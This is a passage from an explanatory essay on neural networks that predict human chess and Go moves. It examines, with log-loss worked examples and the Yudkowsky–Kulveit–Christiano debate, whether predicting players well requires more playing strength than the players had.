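# Whether predicting human game records well requires more capability than the players had

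## Game records and the models that predict them

Chess, Go and shogi players record every move, online servers store billions of games, and rating systems estimate each player's strength at the time. Researchers have used these archives to build move predictors, which are neural networks that take a position and give each legal move the probability that the human player will choose it. A chess engine such as Stockfish instead looks for the best move. If most club players would overlook a winning sacrifice, an engine should find it, while a good predictor of their moves should give it a low probability.

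A model that predicts players' moves is scored on how well it predicts them, not on whether it wins. It is therefore unclear how much ability at the game the model needs, and in particular whether predicting players well, including their mistakes, requires more ability than they had. If it does, some of that ability may never show in the moves the model gives. The answer depends on what the records contain and what the training rewards.

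### Records and ratings

A game record is the written list of moves, usually with a header. Lichess, a free chess server, publishes all its standard rated games since January 2013 in a plain-text format. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, processed about 5.2 billion of its games from 2013 to 2023. According to *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025), the header gives both players' ratings, the time control and details of the event, and the move list may also include computer evaluations, marks such as "!" and "?", and side variations. Many records add clock times and the result. Records don't include the player's thinking, so a queen lost through misjudgment looks the same as one lost because the player released the mouse on the wrong square.

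A rating is a number for playing strength, computed from results alone. In the Elo system the difference *d* between two ratings gives the higher-rated player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point advantage raises it to 0.76, which *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) rounds to a 75% win rate, and a 400-point advantage raises it to 0.91. The scale runs from about 500 for beginners to about 3000 for the top professionals, and a rating of 2500 puts a Lichess player at the 99.6th percentile, according to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024). Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, so 1800 on one server can mean a different strength from 1800 on another. Ratings also depend only on results, so two players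 with the same rating may lose in quite different ways. A rating therefore gives a predictor a useful but coarse description of the player to move.

### From record to probabilities

Training breaks each record into many examples, each consisting of a position, the two players' ratings, the move that followed and the eventual result. The network takes in the position and the ratings and, in a single pass, produces a probability for each legal move and a value estimate, which is its prediction of how the game will end. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the probability of the move played and bring the value estimate closer to the result. The network never tries out moves and looks at the replies, and all its calculation has to fit into a fixed number of layers.

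Maia-3, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), is the strongest published predictor of human chess moves as of May 2026. It represents the board as 64 squares, each with twelve indicators for the kinds of piece that may stand on it, and also receives the seven preceding positions in this form. The rating input is a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and the other for 5000, so a player rated 1500 gets 70% of the first and 30% of the second. The network scores every pair of starting and destination squares, with an adjustment for pawn promotions, and separately estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In training, errors about the result count a tenth as much as errors about the move. Because most Lichess games come from the middle of the rating range, Monroe and colleagues resample them so that all levels count about equally.

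Other models encode the same information differently. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how Maia-2 sorts ratings into eleven categories, each with a learned vector. Allie, built by Zhang and colleagues, takes the whole game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model takes a text as a sequence of words.

### Log loss and its floor

The training target for moves is log loss. Write *x* for everything the predictor receives and q(m | x) for the probability it gives to move *m*. Over N recorded moves the log loss is

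L = −(1/N) Σ log q(mᵢ | xᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the sum is measured in nats. A played move that had probability 1 adds 0 nats, one that had probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one that had probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

The average cannot reach zero, because people with the same rating in the same position do different things. Let p(m | x) be the true share of players who choose *m*. The expected loss at *x* then splits into two parts:

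−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The entropy of the human choices, −Σ p log p, does not depend on the predictor and is the minimum expected loss. The rest of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the true shares and positive otherwise. For a given set of inputs, better modelling can reduce only this second part.

Take a position in which 60% of players choose move A and 40% choose move B. The floor is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats, and a predictor reaches it only by giving exactly those probabilities. Nor can any predictor match more than 60% of the moves, since the best available policy is to name A every time. A flawless model of these players therefore misses two moves in five. Less perfect models compare as follows:

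| Probability given to A / B | Log loss (nats) | Excess over the floor | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.673 | 0 | 60% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.984 | 0.311 | 60% |
| 45% / 55% | 0.718 | 0.045 | 40% |

Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the predictor's most likely move is the one the human played. It depends only on which move the model ranks first, so the overconfident 90/10 model scores as high as the perfect one. The 45/55 model scores 20 points lower, although its probabilities are much closer to the truth than the 90/10 model's. A low score can come from a poor model or from people who are hard to predict, and the score alone does not show which.

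Real predictors show the same pattern. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports a network whose first choice matches 55.23% of moves in Lichess rapid games, while the human's move is among its five most likely 90.95% of the time. In roughly four fifths of the misses, then, the player chose one of the four runners-up. Matching accuracy can also understate progress. For players rated over 2000, Maia-2 matched 53.87% of moves against 53.20% for the best of the older Maia networks, a gain of only 0.67 percentage points. But on another set of positions from players in that class, Tang and colleagues found that perplexity, which is log loss expressed as an effective number of equally likely moves, fell from 4.86 to 4.02.

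Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, go further and argue that matching accuracy penalises natural human variance. They adapted Maia-2 to sixteen world-class players and compared the overall distribution of its moves with each player's. One change to how the program chose its moves cut the matching score from 45.5% to 26.3% but brought the distributions closer together. They concede that some of the closeness may come from smoothing in their method, so the case is suggestive at best. Siu and Istead report the matching score alongside expected accuracy, which is the average probability given to the move played. Expected accuracy uses more of the output but can reward overconfidence. In the 60/40 position, the perfect model scores 52%, while a model that puts all its probability on A scores 60%. Log loss does not reward this overconfidence,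 because the second model's loss would be infinite the first time a player chose B.

The floor also depends on the inputs, because some of the apparent randomness in human moves comes from information the predictor lacks. Suppose that two thirds of the players in the 60/40 position have plenty of time and choose A 80% of the time, while the rest are short of time and choose A 20% of the time. Overall, 60% choose A. A predictor that receives the clock times has a floor of 0.500 nats rather than 0.673, and it can match 80% of the moves.

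### The main predictors and how they compare

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first Maia, a set of nine networks, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned separately, so predictions could vary erratically between neighbouring bands. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in only 1% of sampled positions. In 2024, Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one and raised that share to 27%. Allie, from the same year, is a larger network that started from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It predicts the move, the result, how long the player will think and when the player will resign.

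The main system for Go is the Human SL (supervised learning) network of KataGo, an open-source Go program. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page dates it to July 2024. It predicts moves for players of different ranks and historical periods, and *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) treats it as the Go counterpart of Maia-3. KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare its output to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where "reading" means working out variations. They warn that its predictions are less accurate for the highest ranks, where players read deeply.

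The chess models can be compared because Monroe and colleagues reused a test set that Zhang and colleagues had published. It holds 884,049 positions from blitz games played on Lichess in 2022, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Zhang and colleagues left out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock, which are often close to random.

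| Predictor | Main training material | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | Lichess games, by rating band | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Lichess rapid games | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | General text | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | Lichess blitz games | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | Lichess blitz games | 79 million | 57.1% |

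Each figure has a margin of about 0.1 points, so the ordering is secure, but two rows need some care. Maia-2 learned from rapid games, which are slower than blitz, and it averaged 53.25% on its designers' own test set. GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, continued a game written out as text. It is not known to have been trained specifically for chess, but it has nearly 500 times as many parameters as Allie, and its training text may have included far more chess games. Zhang and colleagues include it for context and do not regard the comparison as fair.

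Part of the gain since Maia-2 comes from giving the network earlier positions as well as the current one. Monroe and colleagues trained small versions of Maia-3 that differed only in how many positions they received. The version given only the current position matched 54.0% of moves, and the version also given the previous seven matched 55.4%. Going back 31 positions did not improve accuracy further. Apart from details such as castling rights and repetitions, earlier moves don't affect which chess move is best, so the benefit must come from what they reveal about the person playing. This fits the finding that the benefit was largest for weak players, whose choices vary most. Kumar S measured a bigger gain from adding the last 20 moves, from 47.61% to 52.85%. However, his position-only network was well below Maia-2's reported accuracy, so some of that gain may have made up for a weak starting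 point.

Clock times also improve predictions. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, November 2026) added them to the Maia-3 design. On newer blitz games, filtered the way Maia-3's designers had filtered theirs, the new model matched 57.88% of moves and Maia-3 matched 57.46%. On a full set that included faster games and time scrambles, the figures were 56.79% and 55.45%. The two systems also differ in training data and method, so a cleaner test is the paper's comparison of two smaller networks that were alike in almost everything except access to the time information. That access raised accuracy by 0.73 percentage points.

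It is unknown how much higher these scores could go. Tang and colleagues put the ceiling "far below 100%" because even a single player does not always choose the same move in the same position. Measuring the ceiling directly would require many decisions by similar players in the same position, but most positions after the opening occur only once. Monroe and colleagues offer indirect evidence. Matching accuracy seems to level off around 50% for weak and intermediate players however good the network is, but larger networks still clearly improve it for strong players. They infer that wrong predictions at lower levels come mostly from randomness in human play, and that more of those at higher levels are the model's errors. They leave open whether the ceiling keeps rising with rating or drops again somewhere above 2600.

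### Choosing a move: temperature, tree search and self-play

A model that predicts human moves gives each possible move a probability, and to make it play, its operator has to choose how to pick among them. The usual control is temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A 60/40 split stays the same at T = 1, becomes 69/31 at T = 0.5, and becomes 98/2 at T = 0.1. Sampling at T = 1 keeps the variety of human play, including the blunder that one player in fifty would make, while near zero the program always plays the most likely move. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda found that, for KataGo's Human SL network, a setting between plain sampling and always playing the top move came closest to the playing strength they wanted.

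Tree search examines continuations before choosing a move. In the common form, Monte Carlo tree search, each round starts from the current position and follows a line of moves, preferring those with a high predicted probability and those that have turned out well so far. When the program reaches an unexamined position, it uses the network's value estimate there to update the average for every move along the line. After some number of rounds, it plays the move it has visited most. Allie's search version averages 50 rounds per move, whereas the strongest engines may assess tens of thousands to millions of positions. Search can also improve prediction. Carlson raised Maia-3's matching score from 60.1% to 66.1% for players rated above 3000 by adding an engine's search results.

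Self-play networks learn without any human games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero start from a network with random weights that plays against itself using tree search. The network then trains to predict how much of the search went to each move and who won, and the improved network plays the next batch of games. After enough rounds, the network and its search together are far stronger than any human. Such a network has the same kind of outputs as a move predictor, and the original Maia borrowed its architecture from AlphaZero. But a 60% probability from Maia estimates the share of people who would play a move, while the same probability from Leela's network estimates the share of the search that would go to it.

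## The argument that predicting a player demands more than playing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, argues that the difficulty of predicting human text isn't limited to the level of human intelligence, or even to that of the cleverest person who wrote any of the text. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and giving probabilities to the next word of every text on the Internet. His well-known argument challenges the assumption, which many people have made, that language models will end up knowing about as much as the people whose text they learn to predict. One might similarly expect a network that learns only from club players' games to end up knowing about as much chess as club players do.

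### From text to game records

Some of his examples rely on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Suppose a web page lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The page's author picked the primes and multiplied them, which a computer does instantly. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first, so to predict what follows it has to find the factors, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to do that when the primes are large. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes the example precise. A fast program can write such documents, but if factoring is as hard as mathematicians believe, then for large enough numbers no efficient model that works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time can come close to reproducing them. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation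 via Sequential Sampling* (2026) credits Wu with a similar observation about generators that keep nothing between steps except the text so far, a limit the page's author avoids by remembering the primes.

In other examples the writer records something that the world produced. Scientists run an experiment because they can't predict the result, and then they only have to report it, whereas a model that predicts the results section has the harder job of working it out beforehand. Writers were still using this form of the argument in mid-2026, when AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* described doctors writing case histories of a disease they do not understand. The doctors need only note that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever, but a model that reliably predicts the fever needs something like a theory of the disease. Ilya Sutskever,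 then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the general point in Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, where he said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

The remaining examples concern people. People make mistakes without effort, but a predictor has to anticipate which mistakes they will make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a person she knows well and can reproduce that person's errors without being equally error-prone herself. He adds that people spend hours or days on texts that a model has to predict in a fixed number of steps.

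Game records involve no factoring and few reports from the outside world. Apart from the result, a player decided everything in a move list, and the moves appear in the order they were played. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, points out that text often gives an outcome before the events that led to it, which makes some text so hard to predict. A model that receives the steps of a process in order need not be more capable than the process to predict them. A chess player looks at the position and then moves, and the predictor starts from the same position. The main exception is the result, which may appear in the header before the moves. A record also leaves out the player's plan, which the player remembers from move to move, much as the page's author remembers the primes. But a plan is usually far easier to guess from a few moves than a prime factor is from a product.

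That leaves the examples about people. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who writes as titotal, put the case in terms of chess. Imagine a much later GPT that has learned from every human game, with engine games and the games of cheats removed. Predicting Magnus Carlsen at his best would need a brilliant understanding of chess, titotal conceded, but the model would be learning to play human chess, and Stockfish would crush it. The argument for game records need not deny the last part. It can be set out like this:

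1. The loss keeps rewarding improvement after the predictor has reached the players' level.
2. What is left to predict includes what each player sees, misses and expects of the opponent.
3. Predicting this takes skill at the game beyond the players' own.
4. A model that predicts well therefore has that skill.

Premise 1 follows from the formula for log loss, provided that "improvement" means better prediction. The formula doesn't include playing strength, so a network that plays exactly as well as a 1500-rated player can still lower its loss if its probabilities are wrong. In a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter reads the whole post as making this point about text, that the training objective keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. With game records, though, human players set a floor on the loss, and the objective rewards no further ability once a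 network reaches it. Factoring gets harder without limit as the numbers grow, but a blitz move comes from one human brain working for a few seconds.

Premise 2 is also hard to dispute. A player who leaves a rook undefended has usually overlooked a threat, and a player who sets a trap expects the opponent to fall into it. Even a network that only predicts the next move can improve its predictions by looking further ahead, because the players chose their moves with later ones in mind. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses the next move in a chess game to illustrate the same incentive in language models. Premise 3 is more doubtful, because it goes from knowing what players see to being stronger than they are.

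### When knowing the best move lowers the loss

In a hypothetical set of similar positions, a player can give up a bishop to attack the enemy king. The sacrifice works in half of them and fails in the rest, depending on a detail several moves deep. Strong players choose it 80% of the time when it works and 5% of the time when it fails, or 42.5% overall.

A predictor that cannot tell the cases apart can do no better than give the sacrifice a probability of 42.5% everywhere. Its average loss is

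−0.425 ln 0.425 − 0.575 ln 0.575 = 0.68 nats

A predictor that can tell whether the sacrifice works assigns it a probability of 80% in the half of positions where it works and 5% in the half where it fails. Its loss is 0.50 nats in the first half and 0.20 in the second. The average is 0.35, roughly half the loss of a predictor that can't tell the positions apart.

Now suppose that weak players face the same positions. They can't see the detail that determines whether the sacrifice works, so they choose it 10% of the time in both cases. The loss is then 0.33 nats whether or not the predictor knows if the sacrifice works, so a grandmaster's understanding of the position would not improve the prediction.

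The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *z* stand for everything the predictor can already work out from its inputs, *m* for the player's move, and *s* for a further fact about the position, such as whether the sacrifice works. Learning to work out *s* lowers the best achievable loss by

H(m | z) − H(m | z, s)

where H is the average entropy of the players' choices, given what follows the bar. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is zero exactly when the choices do not depend on *s* for a given *z*. Skill at the game therefore lowers the loss only where players' choices depend on what the skill reveals. (Strictly speaking, the position already determines whether the sacrifice works. The weaker predictor has all the inputs it needs and lacks the ability to work out the answer.)

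The example does not yet show that the predictor needs *more* skill than the players, since strong players can usually tell when the sacrifice works. Suppose the predictor is exactly as good at this as they are. It makes one judgement per position, and judges that the sacrifice works in 80% of the positions where it does and 5% of those where it doesn't, but its mistakes fall in different positions from the player's. The best probabilities it can then give that the player will sacrifice are 76% after a favourable judgement and 18% after an unfavourable one.

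| What the predictor can work out | Log loss for strong players (nats) | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about whether the sacrifice works | 0.68 | 57.5% |
| One judgement as reliable as a strong player's | 0.51 | 79% |
| Whether the sacrifice works | 0.35 | 87.5% |

Going from equal strength to perfect knowledge of the position lowers the loss by another 0.16 nats. This case gives premise 3 some support, because a predictor only as strong as the players can lower its loss by becoming stronger.

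The predictor could also lower its loss by making the same mistakes as the players. Suppose each strong player always misjudges the same positions. A predictor that knew which positions each player misjudges would have a loss of zero, well below the 0.35 it would get from knowing the truth. It could do this without knowing where the sacrifice really works, as long as it knew where each player believes it does.

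A predictor can also combine playing strength with knowledge of people. Suppose that in half of the positions where the sacrifice works, a simple series of checks follows, and strong players choose it 98% of the time. In the other half, the attack depends on a quiet move, one that gives no check and captures nothing, and they choose it 62% of the time. The average is still 80%, but a predictor that separates the two groups lowers its loss over the whole set from 0.35 to 0.29 nats. To separate them by calculation, it has to find a quiet move that many of these players missed and to have learned that people tend to miss such moves.

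However, a network may not need to calculate. If strong players go by a visible feature of the position, such as whether a knight defends the king, a network can learn that feature and predict their choices equally well without examining the attack. The gain in the formula measures how useful a piece of information is, whether the network obtains it by calculation, by a rule of thumb or by a mixture of the two.

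Ward A, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, notes that a language model's loss counts every piece of text equally, while people care about a small part of it. Log loss likewise gives a routine recapture the same weight as a brilliant sacrifice. If positions like those in the example made up one in fifty of all recorded moves, knowing whether the sacrifice works would lower the average loss by less than 0.007 nats. Maia-2's perplexity of 4.02 for players rated over 2000 corresponds to a log loss of about 1.39 nats, so the improvement would be around half a percent. Over billions of examples a network may well learn something from a gain of that size, but it has many other ways to lower its loss, and some of them may be easier to learn.

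### A copy of the player

The main objection to premise 3 is that the players themselves already contain everything needed to predict them. An exact copy of a 1500-rated player would have the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. If the copy faced the same position many times, with only chance varying between runs, the frequency of each move would, with enough runs, give the true probabilities. Log loss would then fall to its floor, yet the copy would be no stronger than a 1500-rated player. If chance causes most of the player's errors, the copy's most frequent choice may be better than what the player usually does, but that improvement comes from pooling many runs, and no single run requires more skill than the player has.

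*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* considers the same objection for text, that a model "can just model the humans" who wrote the training data. The post answers that the Internet contains more than human thought, such as games between copies of Stockfish, and a model could lower its loss on those games by learning to play at Stockfish's level. This is a good answer for Internet text, but it does not apply to an archive of games between people.

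An older argument also shows only that a perfect predictor is at least as strong as the player, which a copy of the player already is. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. So people usually can't predict a stronger player's exact moves. Yampolskiy (2019) presents a proof of a general version, that no one can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than humans.

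The argument also does not cover predictors that give probabilities. Arbital describes an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities a person would give to Deep Blue's moves. Those probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5% chance are played 5% of the time. When there are twenty legal moves, giving each a 5% chance is enough to be well calibrated, but RandomBlue would still play badly. Calibration alone is therefore not evidence of playing strength, and current predictors of human moves are far from exact.

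Defenders of premise 3 can reply that real networks get much less computation than the copy. The copy may spend as long on each run as the player spent on the move, and it needs many runs. Estimating a 2% chance of a blunder with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 800 runs, or more than an hour if each run lasts five seconds. The network has a single pass. A comment on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives this difference as one way language models might go beyond their training data, since a person may think for a long time about something the model has to predict with relatively little computation.

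AlphaZero's network learns to match the output of a tree search in one pass. In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a dialogue between the LessWrong users habryka and dxu, dxu expects the network's internal calculations to include something people would recognise as looking past the next move. Training a network on the games of players who calculate may push it towards something similar. If a player found a combination after three minutes, the network has to predict in one pass that the player would probably find it.

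To predict a move that a player chose after three minutes' thought, the network's judgement at a glance has to be better than the player's at a glance, but not better than the player's after those three minutes. The network may not manage this, in which case its predictions will be worst where players calculate most deeply. KataGo's warning that its Human SL network is less accurate for the highest ranks fits this outcome.

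The copy also has the advantage of being a copy of the right person. A network usually knows only a rating and some recent moves, and has to allow for many kinds of player. An ideal predictor in that situation would use

q(m | x) = Σₖ P(k | h) pₖ(m | position)

where *h* is the rating and the earlier moves, *k* runs over kinds of player, and pₖ gives the choices of players of kind *k* in the current position. Suppose half of the players at some rating are attackers, who choose a certain type of sacrifice 70% of the time, while the rest are cautious and choose it 10% of the time. With no other information, the right prediction is 40%. If the player has already made one such sacrifice in the game, the probability of an attacker rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the prediction rises to 62.5%.

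Yudkowsky regards this part of the task as harder than the imitation that follows it. In one of his examples, a person makes up nonsense words and simply says them, while the predictor has to give a 20% probability to the next one. To do that, the predictor has to know the person well, perhaps from everything they have ever posted online. The effect is milder in games, where Maia-3 benefits from seeing earlier positions. But the extra work consists of telling players apart, and the formula doesn't require any pₖ to describe a player stronger than those in the records.

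Maia-3 also has to predict players of every level with a single network. To predict players rated 2500 as well as those rated 1100, it needs to encode a good deal of what the 2500-rated players know, and that knowledge stays in its weights when its rating input is 1100. In that sense it can contain more strength than the 1100-rated players whose moves it is predicting. This argument is weaker for the original Maia, whose nine networks each learned from a single rating band. It is also limited by the strength of the best players in the archive, although the network might encode more knowledge than any one of them has. Good players specialise, so predicting all of them well may require combining one player's knowledge of an opening with another's handling of rook endings.

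### Three meanings of "more capability"

These replies support different conclusions, because "more capability than the players had" can mean at least three things. One is more computation per move. Running the copy many times requires this, although each run plays at the player's own level. A network that does in one pass what took a player minutes may need many more elementary operations than the player's first glance did, or it may need to use its operations better. Either way, extra computation used to predict people does not automatically produce better moves.

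More capability can also mean more knowledge of people. A predictor may need to know which threats beginners overlook, which moves show that a player likes to attack, or when someone short of time will make a safe move without thinking. A chess coach knows some of this, but not for millions of players. The dialogue between habryka and dxu includes a comparable claim about language models. dxu asks whether a model that learns from human data would reach the human level internally before its output mirrored people's, and habryka replies that it would develop many vastly superhuman abilities. habryka's examples are knowing more facts, predicting text better and writing code faster than anyone alive. A system could have all of these abilities without being better than people at solving hard new problems.

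The third meaning is greater strength at the game, or the ability to find better moves than the players found. Only this meaning leads to the conclusion that a model of club players may have latent strength well above theirs. The reply about the single pass supports a claim of greater strength only when comparing snap judgements. The need to cover every level suggests that the model is stronger than the weaker players, but only up to about the level of the best ones. The sacrifice example supports greater strength more directly, but only where players' choices vary with the truth about the position and the network has no easier way to predict them.

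More knowledge of people may even reduce the need for playing strength. A network that has learned exactly which tactics 1100-rated players miss can predict their blunders without checking whether each one loses. A network that knows little about people might instead start from a strong estimate of the best move and adjust it for the player's level. Before the 2023 debate, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had similarly noted that a planning algorithm may help to predict which plan a person will follow, in *Against mimicry*, a page from his blog on Arbital.

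### Whether the two tasks can be compared

Yudkowsky ended his post with a claim that went further than his examples. He called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs train on is harder than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of the post. He agreed that training on human text does not limit a model to human intelligence, but he thought Yudkowsky's argument for this was wrong.

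Kulveit argues that human brains work partly by predicting their next sensory inputs. With no limit on resources or required accuracy, this task is about as general and difficult as predicting the Internet, since both would require understanding everything about the world that leaves a trace. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a similar parallel with predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by correcting its predictions of sensory signals. Kulveit concludes that comparing the difficulty of "GPT's task" with that of "being a human" is mostly a "type error", or category mistake. A task's difficulty is definite only when the required level of performance is specified. Even then, one system's success where another fails does not show which is more capable. For example, a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no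 ordinary person can memorise, but people can do many things that a phone cannot.

Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He had not meant to compare that task with every way of describing the brain's work. He was answering people who believed that a system trained to imitate human text could never become smarter than the text. Kulveit agreed that those people were wrong but still rejected the inference from the difficulty of the tasks. In the later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter accused Yudkowsky of making the stronger claim that GPT's task is harder than being human, then retreating to the weaker one when challenged. Others answered that "being an actual human" had always meant having a human level of ability.

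On that reading Yudkowsky's reply works, but he concedes a good deal. For games, the modest claim is that being a 1500-rated player is not enough to predict 1500-rated players well. The middle row of the table above is an example. The missing ability could be strength at the game, but it could equally be knowledge of people or more computation. Kulveit's demand for a required level of performance is useful here too, because "predict human moves" is not a definite task until it has a target, such as matching 57% of the moves in blitz games or coming within 0.05 nats of the floor. At some level of accuracy, further gains might require great playing strength, but that would not establish whether today's predictors have reached that level.

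Kulveit also questions how far training would push a model towards predicting errors. He divides them, with some simplification, into systematic and random ones. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to reproduce the process that caused it. If 1100-rated players keep losing a piece to the same knight fork because they consider only what the opponent attacks now, a network can predict the loss from the current attacks alone, without detecting the fork. Predicting which random errors a person will make is more like predicting lottery numbers. For example, no amount of chess skill helps predict when a player's mouse will slip. Since every real system has limited resources, Kulveit expects it to use them where they reduce its prediction error most.

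The frequency of many blunders depends on how hard the right move was to see, so habit and chance alone do not explain them. In the positions with the quiet move, 38% of strong players declined a winning sacrifice, compared with 2% when the win was simple. A network that only reproduced a habit would miss this difference unless the habit varied with the difficulty of the position. To predict such errors accurately, a network needs some estimate of how difficult the solution is, and finding the solution is one way to get that estimate.

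### What a trained model has learned

Premise 4 moves from what good prediction would require to what a trained network can do. Christiano, who replied to Yudkowsky on the day of the post, agreed that language models are best thought of as predictors and that in the limit they would become much smarter than people. He doubted that much follows from this about models that are nowhere near the limit. A near-perfect loss on GPT-4's task would be far harder to achieve than being human, but GPT-4 is a long way from a perfect loss. He thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss is probably much easier than doing what people do as well as they do it.

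He illustrated the point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if a trained program wins 33% of its games, the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to think that the program knows any cryptography. A program that gives each of the opponent's three moves a probability of one third has a log loss of 1.10 nats. The minimum is zero, and the whole gap is due to what the program has failed to learn.

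The analogy is limited, because predictors of chess moves have clearly learned more than that program. But it shows why "a lower loss would require more strength" does not imply "this network has more strength". Whether the second claim is true depends on how low the network's loss is and what lowered it. Even a very low loss could come largely from knowledge of people.

Christiano also argues that the loss alone does not settle whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what people would say or *by* predicting what they would say. In his example, a language model can forecast the news by predicting the outcome directly or by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the step-by-step forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from having learned to copy useful human reasoning, and the copied steps lead to correct conclusions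 for the same reasons they do when people take them. He expected a model near the limit to have almost no use for copying, but he also expected AI to transform the world well before then, so the balance between the two kinds of thinking would remain an empirical question.

Move lists contain no written reasoning for a network to copy. The network might evaluate moves in order to predict players, or it might produce good moves because players often choose them. In the first case, a network predicting an 1100-rated player might calculate that a sacrifice wins, estimate that such a player would miss it, and assign it a probability of 3%. In the second, it might have learned only that players at this level rarely give up a bishop in similar positions, and assign the same 3% without evaluating whether the sacrifice wins.

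Arbital's *Against mimicry* adds that an imitator may approximate people in unexpected ways when it can't match them exactly. Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person never stacks the blocks that slowly. Log loss would not produce exactly this result in a move predictor, since a network can give a good move a high probability without having to carry out any plan behind it. But a network that can't distinguish winning sacrifices from losing ones still only approximates strong players. It gives the sacrifice a probability of 42.5% everywhere, as if strong players chose it equally often whether it wins or loses.

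## Whether playing strength helps to predict human moves

If good prediction takes skill at the game, a predictor should improve when it becomes more skilled. Superhuman programs predict human moves badly on their own. But when researchers added tree search, or a second, stronger network, to predictors that had learned from human games, the predictions usually improved, especially for strong players.

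### Engines as predictors

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the 2020 paper that introduced Maia, also measured how often existing engines choose the move that a person played. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took 10,000 Lichess games, or roughly 500,000 positions, from each of nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900. They tested fifteen versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, and versions of Leela Chess Zero from different stages of its self-play training. Maia predicted human moves much better than either engine, and Leela did better than Stockfish. Leela's accuracy was about the same for players of every level, while each version of Stockfish matched strong players more often than weak ones.

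In later experiments, networks trained on human games predicted human moves better than networks trained by self-play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested the Maia chess networks for ratings of 1100, 1500 and 1900, which matched 51.1%, 52.4% and 53.2% of the moves by players at those levels. Ogawa, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *More Human-Like Gameplay by Blending Policies From Supervised and Reinforcement Learning*, tested Leela's network without search. It matched fewer of the moves by players rated 1900 than a small human-trained network, which matched about 47%, and it did even worse for weaker players. The gap is wider in Go. On professional games, Jacob and colleagues found that three KataGo self-play networks, ranging from upper-amateur to superhuman strength, matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of the moves, compared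 with 57.8% for a network trained on professional games.

So superhuman strength is no substitute for learning from people. But among the versions of Stockfish in the 2020 experiment, the strongest were the best at predicting players of almost every level, including fairly weak players. A likely reason is that a shallow search makes Stockfish err in ways that people don't. For example, a weak player and a strong engine will both recapture a queen, but an engine limited to a shallow search may play a move that neither would consider.

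The comparison with Maia can't show whether playing strength helps a predictor already trained on human games. Stockfish's choice may be a poor prediction of a club player's move by itself and still improve the predictions of a model trained on human games. Measuring any improvement requires starting with such a model and increasing its playing strength.

### Search that stays close to the human prediction

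Maia's developers found that adding tree search with a standard engine's settings made its predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues tried again with settings that kept the search closer to the network's predictions of human moves. They used the three Maia networks and a Go network of their own, trained on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014.

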